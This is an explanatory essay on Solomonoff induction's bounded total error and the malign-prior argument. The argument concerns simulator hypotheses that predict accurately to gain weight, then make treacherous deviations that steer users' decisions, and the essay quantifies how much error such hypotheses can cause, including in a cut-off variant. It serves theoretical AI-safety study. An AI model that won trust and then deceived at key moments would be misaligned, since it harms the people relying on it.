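# Solomonoff induction's bounded total error and the strategy of deviating once

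## Solomonoff induction and the simulators it might contain

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives more initial weight to shorter programs, and then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict the data well. Its forecast is the weighted average of all their forecasts. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe it as a gold standard, worth approximating even though nobody can carry it out exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is more doubtful and concludes that no prediction method can be truly universal.

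Solomonoff induction has an unusual guarantee. If some computable process generates the data, the method's total prediction error stays finite however long the sequence runs. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some short programs compute whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who might try to influence the predictions for their own ends. The guarantee does not obviously resolve this worry.

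### Hypotheses, programs and weights

The data is a string of bits, such as the output of a camera. A hypothesis is a rule, computable by a program, that gives a probability for the next bit after any sequence of earlier bits. One hypothesis is that each bit is a fair coin flip. Another is that the bits are the binary digits of pi, which gives probability one to a particular digit at each step. A hypothesis may, but need not, describe a mechanism behind the data. For example, a program could simulate a universe from a starting state and some laws of physics, and read the bits off one small part of it.

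A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor that averages over all such hypotheses. To set the weights it needs a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. The complexity K of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on that machine, and the hypothesis starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus K. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore starts at 1/1024, and an 11-bit one at half of that. These starting weights are the universal prior. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the whole construction in one line:

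$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)} \cdot \nu(x)$$

Here x is a string of bits, ν ranges over the hypotheses, and ν(x) is the probability that ν assigns to x. Given x, the inductor assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 1.

The penalty for length can be explained by supposing that coin flips determine the machine's input. The chance that the flips spell out a given program of n bits is 2 to the minus n, so each extra bit halves it. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the probability of getting x from a machine with this random input agrees with the weighted average above, up to a constant factor. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore follows from treating all input strings of the same length as equally likely. One can also count every program that computes a hypothesis, not just the shortest. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds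 the theory that way and finds that the resulting weights differ meaningfully from those based on K.

Sterkenburg questions whether simplicity explains the inductor's reliability. On his account, the inductor is reliable because it gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and a great many weightings do that. This seems right about eventual success. But the worry about simulators concerns how much weight particular hypotheses get, which depends heavily on the preference for short programs.

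The definition has two limitations. First, the inductor is uncomputable, because for any computable predictor one can build a computable sequence that defeats it, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Second, the weights depend on the chosen universal machine, and any string, however complex, has a complexity of 1 on some contrived machine. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that one should choose a "natural" machine without such built-in biases, though they concede that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists.

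### How the weights change

After each bit, the inductor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that bit, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Each rescaled weight is the hypothesis's posterior weight, its share of the average given the data so far.

This process is often easier to follow by adding penalties than by multiplying probabilities. The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A hypothesis that gave the actual bit probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and one that gave it 1/4 has a loss of two. The loss is zero if the hypothesis was certain of the right answer and infinite if it was certain of the wrong one, in which case it drops out of the average for good. Complexity and log loss are both measured in bits, so they can be added. Before rescaling, a hypothesis with complexity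 K and total log loss L has weight 2^−(K + L).

In a toy example with three hypotheses, "fair coin" has a 2-bit program, "mostly ones" (each bit is a 1 with probability 3/4) has a 3-bit program, and "repeat 110 forever" has a 5-bit program. Their weights start at 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The data are 110110.

| Bits seen so far | Fair coin | Mostly ones | Repeat 110 | Probability the average gave to the latest bit |
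|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% | – |
| 1 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 61.5% |
| 11 | 38.1% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 65.6% |
| 110 | 39.0% | 22.0% | 39.0% | 48.8% |
| 1101 | 26.0% | 22.0% | 52.0% | 75.0% |
| 11011 | 16.0% | 20.2% | 63.8% | 81.5% |
| 110110 | 10.4% | 6.6% | 83.0% | 76.9% |

"Mostly ones" leads after two bits, then loses about half its share of the weight when the first zero arrives. "Repeat 110", the longest program, starts far behind but incurs no loss, and after six observations it has most of the weight. Its length plus total loss is 5 + 0 = 5 bits, compared with 2 + 6 = 8 for "fair coin" and about 3 + 5.7 = 8.7 for "mostly ones". Its three-bit lead over "fair coin" gives it eight times the weight.

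The ratio between two hypotheses' weights changes only when their losses differ. If both give the same probability to every bit that arrives, the ratio stays the same no matter how much data there is. A false hypothesis can therefore keep its weight for a very long time if it makes the same predictions as the true one.

The true hypothesis is the computable probability distribution that in fact generates the data. The assumption that such a distribution exists is called realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents who are part of the world they reason about, defines it as the condition that the true environment has at least some probability in the prior. A Solomonoff inductor meets this condition whenever the data come from a computable process, because it gives every computable distribution a positive starting weight. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the assumption very weak because,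 they say, every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians are.

Solomonoff induction keeps a fairly strong guarantee on its predictions even without the realizability assumption. On any sequence, its total log loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. But *Embedded Agency* points out that the existing optimality results for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the universal prior to choose its actions, do require realizability.

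### The malign-prior argument

Christiano's argument relies on short programs being able to run enormous computations. A few instructions can specify simple laws of physics and a starting state, then run the resulting universe long enough for intelligent agents to evolve. A few more can pick a location in that universe and convert what happens there into a string of bits. Agents who understood their physics could work out which locations a short program would be likely to read, and could try to control what appears there. They might do so because someone elsewhere may be using a Solomonoff inductor to make decisions, and controlling its predictions would give them some control over those decisions. They would then predict that user's data accurately, which keeps the weight of their hypothesis up, until a false prediction served their purposes. Such agents are called simulators. A malign hypothesis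 is one whose output they control to influence the inductor's users, and a treacherous deviation is their deliberate false prediction.

The best-known restatement is Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Xu asks which is the shortest program that predicts what a certain person types next. One candidate simulates the person and the immediate surroundings. Others simulate the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The bigger simulation may well be the shorter program, because the first moment of a universe is probably simpler to describe than the state of a planet, although the program then needs extra bits to locate the person. Running time does not count against a program. The last candidate simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and reads off what the person types in their simulation. If that universe is sufficiently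 simpler than ours, this program could be the shortest.

To estimate how short a simulator program might be, Xu uses the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Enthusiasts who compete to write tiny programs have implemented it in 6 bytes in one language, with perhaps 4 bytes of real information. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that samples one cell at long intervals. The total is roughly 16 bytes, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. By comparison, Xu guesses that any important decision made with the universal prior would be based on at least a million bytes of observations.

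The figure of 8 bytes for a pattern that gives rise to intelligent life is a guess, and Xu claims no expertise on the point. A malign hypothesis also takes more bits to specify than a universe with agents in it, because the simulators must choose this user's data out of everything they might predict. Christiano answers that this choice need not add many bits. If a civilisation adopts a given strategy with a probability of one in a thousand, that adds only about 10 bits.

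The honest program, which computes our universe and reads off the camera's output, must also specify the camera among all the places in the universe from which one could read bits. Christiano expects this to take a fair number of bits, because nothing in fundamental physics singles out a camera on a particular planet. Simulators care only about data that feed into decisions, so they start with far fewer places to consider. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reduces the comparison roughly to whether it takes more bits to give the physics of the simulators' universe or to point to one particular observer in ours. Wyeth, previously a sceptic, now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument. He still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, because the simulators' universe would have to meet a long list of conditions,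 including a large supply of computing power and inhabitants who care a great deal about influencing other universes.

Christiano thought it plausible that simulators hold more than a millionth, or a billionth, of the weight in cases where the prior does anything interesting. Those shares amount to handicaps of only about 20 and 30 bits, which a hypothesis could quickly make up by predicting a long stream of camera data slightly better than its rivals. He also argued that the simulators' share would on average grow with the data, because they aim at exactly the sequences that users feed to the inductor when something important is at stake.

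The inductor's uncomputability is awkward for the argument's supporters, because agents inside a computable universe cannot run an inductor or exactly simulate anyone who does. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) is therefore unsure what it means for these agents to search for universes in which someone uses the universal prior. Presumably they would have to reason about it approximately, as people do. Discussion has continued, and *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

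Suppose the argument is right this far, and some simulators do hold weight in the average. They can keep it only by predicting well, and a theorem bounds the total error that they and all other false hypotheses can together cause. The complexity of the true hypothesis determines this bound. What harm can the simulators do within it?

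## Why total prediction error is bounded by the complexity of the truth

Solomonoff proved the theorem in 1978, fourteen years after publishing the method. It limits the total difference between the inductor's probabilities and the true ones to an amount proportional to the complexity of the true hypothesis. The proof uses little more than the definition of the average and the basic properties of logarithms.

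### The proof

Let μ be the true hypothesis and K its complexity. The inductor's probability for a string x is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and the true hypothesis contributes the term 2^−K · μ(x). No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as this single term:

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K}\mu(x)$$

If the truth has a 10-bit program, the inductor gives every string at least 1/1024 of the probability that the truth gives it. This bound holds for strings of any length.

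Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about losses:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K$$

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the left side is the inductor's total log loss on x. (If the starting weights sum to less than one, rescaling them only lowers this loss.) The first term on the right is the total log loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. The inductor's excess log loss, the difference between these two totals, is at most K bits.

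The argument so far does not depend on μ being true. Sterkenburg proves the same inequality for any weighted average of predictors. On every sequence, the loss of the average exceeds the loss of any one member by at most the negative logarithm of that member's starting weight.

But a limit on excess loss does not by itself limit errors, because the excess at a single step can be negative. Suppose the next bit is a fair coin flip and the inductor gives heads a probability of 0.6. If heads comes up, the inductor's loss is 0.74 bits, while the true probability would have given a loss of 1 bit. The inductor's excess loss is then −0.26 bits by luck, and negative values like this could offset serious errors at other steps.

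This is where the assumption that μ generates the data comes in. Had the coin landed tails, the inductor would have lost 0.32 bits more than the truth. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, the average excess is positive, at about 0.03 bits. In general, if the true probability of a 1 is y and the inductor gives it z, the expected excess loss at that step is

$$D = y\log_2\frac{y}{z} + (1-y)\log_2\frac{1-y}{1-z}$$

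This quantity is the relative entropy. It is zero when z equals y and positive otherwise, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. Averaging the earlier inequality over all strings of length n, each in proportion to its true probability, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[D_t] \le K$$

Here D_t is the relative entropy at step t, and E is the average over possible earlier data. No term is negative and K does not depend on n, so the bound also holds for the infinite sum, and the total expected excess log loss is at most K bits. Hutter (2000) bases all the error estimates in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* on this inequality. Hutter defines the inductor through programs with random input, which adds to K a constant that does not depend on the data.

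### From log loss to differences in probability

Solomonoff stated the 1978 theorem in terms of squared differences between the inductor's probabilities and the true ones. Pinsker's inequality connects the two forms. For binary data it is

$$2(y-z)^2 \le y\ln\frac{y}{z} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}$$

The right side is the relative entropy again, in natural logarithms, so one bit becomes ln 2, or about 0.69. Both sides are zero when z = y. With y fixed, the left side has a slope of 4(z − y) in z, and the right side has a slope of (z − y)/(z(1 − z)). Since z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4, the right side grows at least as fast as the left as z moves away from y, so the inequality holds.

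Applying this at every step and adding up gives Solomonoff's form of the theorem, in which ξ_t and μ_t are the inductor's probability and the true probability that bit t is a 1:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{K\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.35K$$

In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) calls the bound on total prediction error "a very powerful result", since it stays the same however much data there is.

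The squared form is easier to picture, but it discards information about how confident an error was. If the next bit is certain to be a 1, giving it a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion produces a squared error of almost exactly 1 either way, but the log loss is about 10 bits in the first case and 30 in the second. An extremely confident error therefore uses up much more of the K bits than you would expect from the squared error.

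### Counting the errors

For deterministic data, such as the digits of pi, a predictor that always picks the bit to which the inductor gives the higher probability makes at most K mistakes. Whenever it picks the wrong bit, the inductor has given the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so the total weight of all hypotheses, before rescaling, falls by at least half. This total starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes it is at most 2^−m. It also never falls below 2^−K, because the true hypothesis gives every bit that arrives a probability of one and so keeps all of its original weight. Therefore, m is at most K.

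The argument relies on averaging over hypotheses. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, compare this with following only the single best hypothesis at each step. An error by the average eliminates half of the hypotheses by weight, but an error by the single best hypothesis may eliminate only that one, so the error bounds for the second method can be exponentially worse. They also show that for deterministic data, the probabilities the inductor gives to wrong bits sum to at most K ln 2, whether or not it names a bit.

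When the data involve chance, even a perfect predictor makes mistakes, so it is more useful to count the steps at which the inductor's probability is wrong by more than some amount ε. Each such step adds more than ε² to the sum of squares, so the expected number of these steps is at most K ln 2 / (2ε²). Halving ε therefore quadruples the limit.

The expected number of errors could be small even if a few sequences had vastly more. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that such sequences are unlikely. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. The probability that the total distance over all time exceeds K ln 2 by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than one in 20,000 for c = 20.

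Hutter shows that other starting weights, if a short program can compute them, improve on the limit by at most a constant, and that for most truths a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable. In the deterministic case, these errors are unavoidable because each binary observation gives at most one bit of information about the truth, according to Chernov and colleagues. Any positive weighting gives a finite limit, but the size of the limit for each truth depends on the preference for short programs, and therefore on the choice of universal machine.

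### Comparison with a predictor that uses the true probabilities

The 1978 squared-error theorem allows the inductor's expected number of errors to be infinite even when a predictor with access to the true probabilities has a finite expected number. This limitation motivated Hutter's 2000 paper. For example, suppose that predictor errs at step n with a probability of about 1/n², and the inductor with a probability of about 1/n. The predictor's expected number of errors would be finite and the inductor's infinite, yet the squared differences would still have a finite sum, as the theorem requires.

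Hutter excludes it with a direct comparison. Let E be the expected number of errors, over the first n steps, of a predictor that always names the bit with the higher true probability. If a second predictor names the bit with the higher probability according to the inductor, its expected number of errors is larger than E by less than

$$H + \sqrt{4EH + H^2}$$

where H is the expected excess log loss in natural units, at most K ln 2 plus a constant. If E is finite, the inductor's errors are finite too. If E grows without limit, the extra errors grow at most in proportion to its square root, so the two error rates converge. No predictor of any kind, computable or not, has a lower expected number of errors than E. The inductor's forecasts are therefore nearly as good, by this measure, as any forecasts could be.

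### An example with a 100-bit truth

If the true hypothesis has a complexity of 100 bits, it starts with a weight of 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Ignoring additive constants, the limits are as follows.

| Quantity, over all time | Limit | With K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected excess log loss | K bits | 100 bits |
| Expected sum of squared differences | K ln 2 / 2 | 34.7 |
| Errors in naming the next bit (deterministic data) | K | 100 |
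| Total probability given to wrong bits (deterministic data) | K ln 2 | 69.3 |
| Expected number of steps wrong by more than 0.5 | 2K ln 2 | 139 |
| Expected number of steps wrong by more than 0.1 | 50K ln 2 | 3,466 |
| Expected number of steps wrong by more than 0.01 | 5,000K ln 2 | 346,574 |

These limits are different ways to measure the same 100 bits, so the inductor cannot reach all of them at once. On deterministic data, the inductor uses one bit at a step where it gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2, and about ten bits where it gives the actual bit a probability of 1/1000. The 100 bits therefore allow a hundred even guesses or about ten confident errors.

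The limits can look small or large depending on the task. In Hutter's example of a betting game, a dealer rolls one of two dice each round, chosen by a fixed rule. One die has four black faces and two white, and the other has two black and four white. A player pays $3 a round and receives $5 for naming the colour correctly. Someone who knows the rule names the more likely colour, is wrong a third of the time, and makes an average profit of a third of a dollar per round. By Hutter's bound, a player who instead relies on the inductor will be in profit after about 330 ln 2 × K rounds, which is roughly 23,000 rounds when K = 100.

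Hutter notes that the true number might be smaller, and counting the large deviations confirms this. The inductor favours the wrong colour only when its probability is off by at least 1/6, which happens at no more than 1,248 steps in expectation. Each of these steps adds a third of an error on average, so the expected total is at most 416 extra errors. At $5 each, they cost at most $2,080, which the player recovers in about 6,200 rounds. In this game, every error costs the same and the player can continue for as long as necessary, so an eventual profit is guaranteed if the number of extra errors is finite.

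### The remaining error budget

The proof can also start partway through the data. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of w after the inductor has seen a string x. The inductor's probability for any continuation is then at least w times the true probability. Chernov and colleagues point out that this limits the expected excess loss on all future data to −log₂ w bits, which is the error budget.

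The budget starts at K bits, or slightly less if the starting weights sum to less than one, and falls by exactly the inductor's excess log loss. In the toy example from the previous section, "repeat 110" starts with 7.7% of the weight, so if it is true, the budget starts at 3.7 bits. Over the six observations, the average has a total loss of 3.4 bits and the true hypothesis has none, which leaves a budget of about 0.3 bits. This corresponds to the 83% share in the last row of the table.

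For deterministic data, the budget can only fall. Once the truth has more than half the weight, the budget is below one bit, and a predictor that always predicts the more likely bit makes no further errors. When the truth has 99% of the weight, the budget is 0.015 bits. Every error that a false hypothesis causes uses up some of the budget, whether or not simulators are behind the hypothesis.

When the data are random, the budget can also rise if the inductor predicts better than the true hypothesis. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads a thousand times in a row. The true hypothesis has a loss of 1,000 bits. The inductor soon assigns heads a high probability and has a much smaller loss, so the budget rises to around 1,000 bits. On the next flip, the inductor gives tails a tiny probability, although the true probability is still one half. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem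 bounds an average over all possible sequences of flips, and a thousand heads in a row is extremely unlikely.

The budget is only an upper limit, and here it is far too high. Another hypothesis in the average is "a thousand heads, then a fair coin". It is false, since the coin was fair all along, but it agrees with the truth about every future flip. It has no loss on the data so far, and its program is short because 1,000 is easy to specify. When the first tails appears, this hypothesis and others like it gain most of the weight. The future excess loss is perhaps 20 or 30 bits, depending on the machine. The inductor can thus predict well even when the true hypothesis has almost no weight, as long as false hypotheses that make the same future predictions have enough.

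### What the data reveal about the truth

The posterior weight keeps an account of the budget but does not explain how much a given set of data should reduce it. One would expect fewer future errors if the data already contain most of the information about the truth. Chernov and colleagues make this precise with conditional complexity, K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it has x as an input. They prove that the expected excess loss on future data is at most

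$$K(\mu\,|\,x) + K(\ell(x))$$

bits plus a constant, where ℓ(x) is the length of x.

In one example, each observation is a whole picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and the true sequence repeats the same picture forever. A picture without any regularities takes about 6.3 million bits to specify, so the original theorem allows an excess loss of about 6.3 million bits. But after the first picture, a short program can copy it from the data and repeat it. The conditional complexity is then a small constant, and so is the limit on all future excess loss. Almost all of the excess loss comes from the first picture, which no predictor could have anticipated without prior knowledge of it.

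Chernov and colleagues show that the second term in the limit, the complexity of the length, cannot simply be removed. Their example is a truth that produces l zeros and then ones forever. Just before the switch, the data are l zeros, and a program with this string as input can compute the moment of the switch from its length, so the conditional complexity is very small. But the inductor has also processed all the shorter runs of zeros, and nothing in the data distinguished this run as the last, so the inductor gives the first 1 a probability of only about 2^−K(l). For a typical l of around a million, K(l) is about 20 bits or more, so the probability is around one in a million or less.

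This example resembles a treacherous deviation, though it involves no simulators. Hypotheses that have made the same predictions for a million steps differ at one step, and the ones with most of the weight are wrong. The inductor makes a single, very confident error after a perfect record. This is consistent with the theorem because the complexity of the truth includes the bits that specify the switch.

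Chernov and colleagues also prove a second limit, which does not grow with the length of typical data. It requires the conditional program to give the same answer however the data continue, so that the program cannot exploit the length of x. It also replaces the complexity of the length with the complexity of the randomness deficiency, a measure of how untypical the data are:

$$d_\mu(x) = \log_2 \frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

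The deficiency is small for typical data and close to 1,000 for the thousand heads, but specifying a number near 1,000 takes only about ten bits plus a little overhead. The new limit is therefore much closer to the true future loss than the error budget was.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds the total error but gives no separate bound for each step. Solomonoff infers from the finite total that errors on individual bits must fall faster than 1/n. This is true for most steps but need not be true for all, since a finite sum can include a large term at step one thousand and another at step one billion. Rathmanner and Hutter state the result correctly for deterministic data, where the error is below 1/n at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. In the 2007 paper, Hutter writes that after a fixed number of observations the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

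Hutter found a weak bound for single steps. If the data have been all ones, the inductor gives a zero at step n a probability of about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. This is small for most large n but rises at numbers with short descriptions. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, a zero is extremely improbable after a million ones, but even more improbable after 982,093 ones. For more complex sequences the bound quickly becomes useless, because Hutter's proof multiplies it by 2 to the power of twice the sequence's complexity. For a 100-bit sequence the factor is 2^200, so the bound on the probability stays above one until n has a complexity of more than 200 bits. Leaving constants aside, no number below about 10^55 is that complex.

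For the same reason, the theorem gives no time by which errors must stop. Rathmanner and Hutter note that an environment may produce a long, simple sequence and then change to a complicated pattern. The original limit already covers this, because K is the complexity of the whole truth, including the part that has yet to appear. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many questions about algebra and then gets questions about linguistics, and describes the complexity as suddenly increasing at that point. It may be clearer to say that the full truth was complex all along, and that the algebra questions had tested only a simple part of it. A long run of accurate predictions is therefore weak evidence that the total error is close to the limit. Nor can we calculate the limit directly, since K is uncomputable.

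The limits on squared differences also depend on realizability, because K is undefined if no computable distribution generates the data. The guarantee on log loss relative to computable predictors still holds, and Rathmanner and Hutter use it to show that the inductor can predict a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. A simple computable rule based on the frequency of heads does well on such a coin, and the inductor's expected loss exceeds the rule's by at most the rule's complexity. But the guarantee is weak if every computable predictor does badly, since it only ensures that the inductor does almost as well as the best of them.

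Sterkenburg considers this comparison with computable predictors more promising than the claim that nature is computable, since computable methods are plausibly the only ones people can develop. But the inductor itself is not computable, and any computable approximation loses the universal guarantee. Computable learners can still have similar bounds for narrower sets of hypotheses. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory gives little practical guidance on which approximation to use. That is a serious objection to the inductor as a model for real prediction systems. It has less force against the theorem, which is about the idealised inductor, as is Christiano's argument.

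Finally, the theorem covers only predictions whose outcomes the inductor later observes. If the result of an event never enters the data, a false answer about it doesn't reduce the hypothesis's weight, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of such answers. Partial feedback also weakens the guarantee. In a variant of the repeated picture that Chernov and colleagues describe, the predictor never sees the picture and learns only whether its guess was right. In the worst case it has to try every possible picture, and the limit on errors rises from about K to about 2^K. For a truth of 100 bits, the limit rises from about 100 errors to about 10^30.

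## The view that the bound keeps malign hypotheses in check

The theorem also applies to hypotheses that contain minds. A false prediction reduces a hypothesis's weight just as much when it comes from a civilisation with a plan as when it comes from a bad theory of physics. Simulators may be far more intelligent than the inductor's users and willing to wait millions of years, but they can influence the forecast only through the weight of their hypothesis, which a confident false prediction destroys.

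With deterministic data, a malign hypothesis that loses weight relative to the true hypothesis can never regain it. The true hypothesis assigns probability one to every bit that occurs, so no other hypothesis can predict any bit better.

With random data, a malign hypothesis can gain weight relative to the truth by luck, but not on average. Suppose the next bit is 1 with true probability y, and the malign hypothesis gives it probability z. The ratio of the malign hypothesis's weight to the truth's is multiplied by z/y with probability y, and by (1 − z)/(1 − y) with probability 1 − y. The expected factor is z + (1 − z), which is 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the ratio ever growing a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. Christiano's suggestion that simulators could quickly make up a handicap of 20 or 30 bits therefore works only against rivals that don't give the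 true probabilities.

### The cost of a whole population

There might be a huge number of malign hypotheses, each of which would make one false prediction and lose its weight as a result. Defenders of the reassuring view can reply that the total error from these predictions depends only on the hypotheses' combined weight.

Let w be the weight of the true hypothesis and M the total weight of the malign ones. M/w is the malign odds. Suppose the data are deterministic and have already eliminated every other hypothesis. Each malign hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one until its own time to deviate, when it assigns probability 1 to the wrong bit and is eliminated.

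At each step, the inductor's probability for the actual bit is the weight of the hypotheses that predict it, divided by all the weight that remains. If the first group to deviate has weight m₁, this probability is (w + M − m₁)/(w + M). The remaining weight is then w + M − m₁, which becomes the denominator when the next group deviates. The probability of the whole true sequence is the product of these fractions:

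$$\frac{w+M-m_1}{w+M}\cdot\frac{w+M-m_1-m_2}{w+M-m_1}\cdots\frac{w}{w+m_k}=\frac{w}{w+M}$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and the sizes and dates of the groups disappear. The inductor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the result:

$$\log_2\left(1+\frac{M}{w}\right)$$

The simulators cannot make the inductor lose more than this, however they time their deviations. The total is smaller if some of them never deviate, or if other hypotheses in the average keep agreeing with the truth. Giving the wrong bit a probability below one, so as to survive and deviate again, does not help them either. The formula is a special case of the inequality Sterkenburg proves for any weighted average, with the truth's share set to w/(w + M). It therefore also limits the excess log loss on random data.

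If the malign odds are one in a million, all the malign hypotheses together can add at most about 1.4 millionths of a bit to the inductor's total error. If the data are also deterministic, the inductor never gives any of their false predictions a probability above one in a million. The limit rises to one bit at malign odds of one, and once the odds are large, each doubling adds about one more bit.

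At malign odds of 1,023, the total weight is 1,024 times the truth's, so the simulators have exactly 10 bits to spend. They could divide them evenly in several ways:

| Number of errors | Total weight before and after each error, as a multiple of the truth's | Probability given to the wrong bit | Loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 → 1 | 99.9% | 10 bits |
| 2 | 1,024 → 32 → 1 | 96.9% | 5 bits |
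| 5 | 1,024 → 256 → 64 → 16 → 4 → 1 | 75% | 2 bits |
| 10 | halves each time | 50% | 1 bit |
| 100 | falls by 6.7% each time | 6.7% | 0.1 bits |

For the inductor to make a single error with 99.9% confidence, all the malign hypotheses must predict the same wrong bit at the same time. Suppose instead that there are 1,023 malign hypotheses, each with the same weight as the truth, and that they deviate one at a time. At each deviation, the hypotheses that have not yet deviated still predict the correct bit. The inductor therefore gives the first false prediction a probability of 1/1,024, the next 1/1,023, and so on down to 1/2 for the last. Only eight of the 1,023 false predictions get a probability above 10%.

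*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists coordination between simulators in different universes as a possible obstacle. None of the simulators can run an inductor, so they may find it hard to reason about one another. Coordination matters less if one malign hypothesis is several bits shorter than the rest, because that hypothesis may then have most of the malign weight.

Wyeth also describes how the malign odds should fall over time. One can group the hypotheses that each predict an intervention at a particular moment into one that predicts an intervention at an unknown moment. Each important moment that passes normally is evidence against this combined hypothesis, so the inductor should eventually learn that no such intervention is coming. But Wyeth expects this learning to be slow, and thinks the possibility of an intervention could affect predictions for many years,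 especially around important decisions.

Wyeth quotes Wei Dai, who doubts, in a reply to an earlier post, that the odds fall at all. Dai argues that simulators could stop each simulation after its intervention and start a new one from the real, undisturbed history, so the simulations' combined weight would not fall relative to the real world's. But the calculation above already includes the restarted simulations. A program that reads its output from a simulation with a later intervention is one of the hypotheses in the average from the beginning, with a fixed starting weight. New simulations can spread the malign weight over more moments and so slow its decline, but they cannot add to the total of log₂(1 + M/w) bits.

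### A dispute over what the bound rules out

In 2025, two commenters under Wyeth's post argued about how reassuring the error bounds should be. The one who defended the bounds, apparently the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, found none of the arguments against the universal prior convincing and guessed that the malign-prior argument would fail once somebody tried to formalise it. The defender also proposed studying a version of the inductor that considers only programs up to some fixed length and running time. This version is computable, though it needs far too much computation to run in practice, and it keeps a similar error bound.

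Bushnaq (2025) later gave the details in *From SLT to AIT*. Every string of T bits is a program, and all of them have the same starting weight. The machine has limited memory and halts after a set number of steps. Short programs still have an advantage, because if a program needs only C bits, the other T − C bits can take any values without changing what it computes. The strings that implement it therefore have at least 2^−C of the total weight.

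The true hypothesis may need too much time or memory to be among these programs. The bound therefore uses any program ν that does run within the limits:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total log loss}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{total log loss of } \nu] + C(\nu)$$

If some program of 1,000 bits predicts the data efficiently and well, cut-off induction does as well as that program, to within 1,000 bits over all time. Bushnaq points out that people predict much of the world with practical amounts of computation, but does not claim to know why such efficient predictors exist for so many real problems. Changing the universal machine adds only the length of a translating program to the bound, if the new machine has somewhat more time and memory.

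Christiano's argument needs programs that compute whole universes, which a limit on running time would seem to exclude. The other commenter, a critic of the bounds, replied that the same limit usually excludes our own universe too. The critic said the remaining programs would not resemble scientific theories, and one of them could be another learning algorithm with a better prior and possibly its own goals. The defender thought it very unlikely that the shortest way to run a particular program would be to run a general learner that then runs it. The critic answered that many learning algorithms can easily be shorter to describe than even a moderately complex world.

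The critic could be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the regularities of the world take 10,000 bits to specify directly, and a learning algorithm takes 500. If the algorithm's own prior suits this world well enough that it loses only 8,000 bits while learning them, its length plus loss is 8,500 bits. It then stays 1,500 bits ahead of the direct description, even after both predict perfectly. A learning algorithm could acquire most of the weight in this way, though this does not show that it would have goals.

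Cut-off induction also loses one of the protections described above. No hypothesis can expect to out-predict the truth, but a malign program may well out-predict the best honest program that runs within the limits. If it does so by 0.001 bits per step for a million steps, it builds up a lead of 1,000 bits. If nothing else in the average predicts as well, the program could use up this lead by making about a hundred errors at 99.9% confidence, and the total loss would still satisfy the bound. The users would then have a predictor as good overall as the honest program, but the simulators would choose where its errors fall.

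The critic asked how anyone could know that the predictor has no goals of its own, when its hypotheses need not describe reality. The defender answered, "Because we have the prediction error bounds." The critic objected that the bounds were asymptotic or applied only to the average case, and offered to "maybe pay $400" for a post explaining how they rule out programs with goals. The defender explained that the bound covers total expected loss over all data points. The critic already knew this bound, and replied that malign hypotheses also predict very well on average, so they exist "well below the bound" and can time their deliberate errors carefully.

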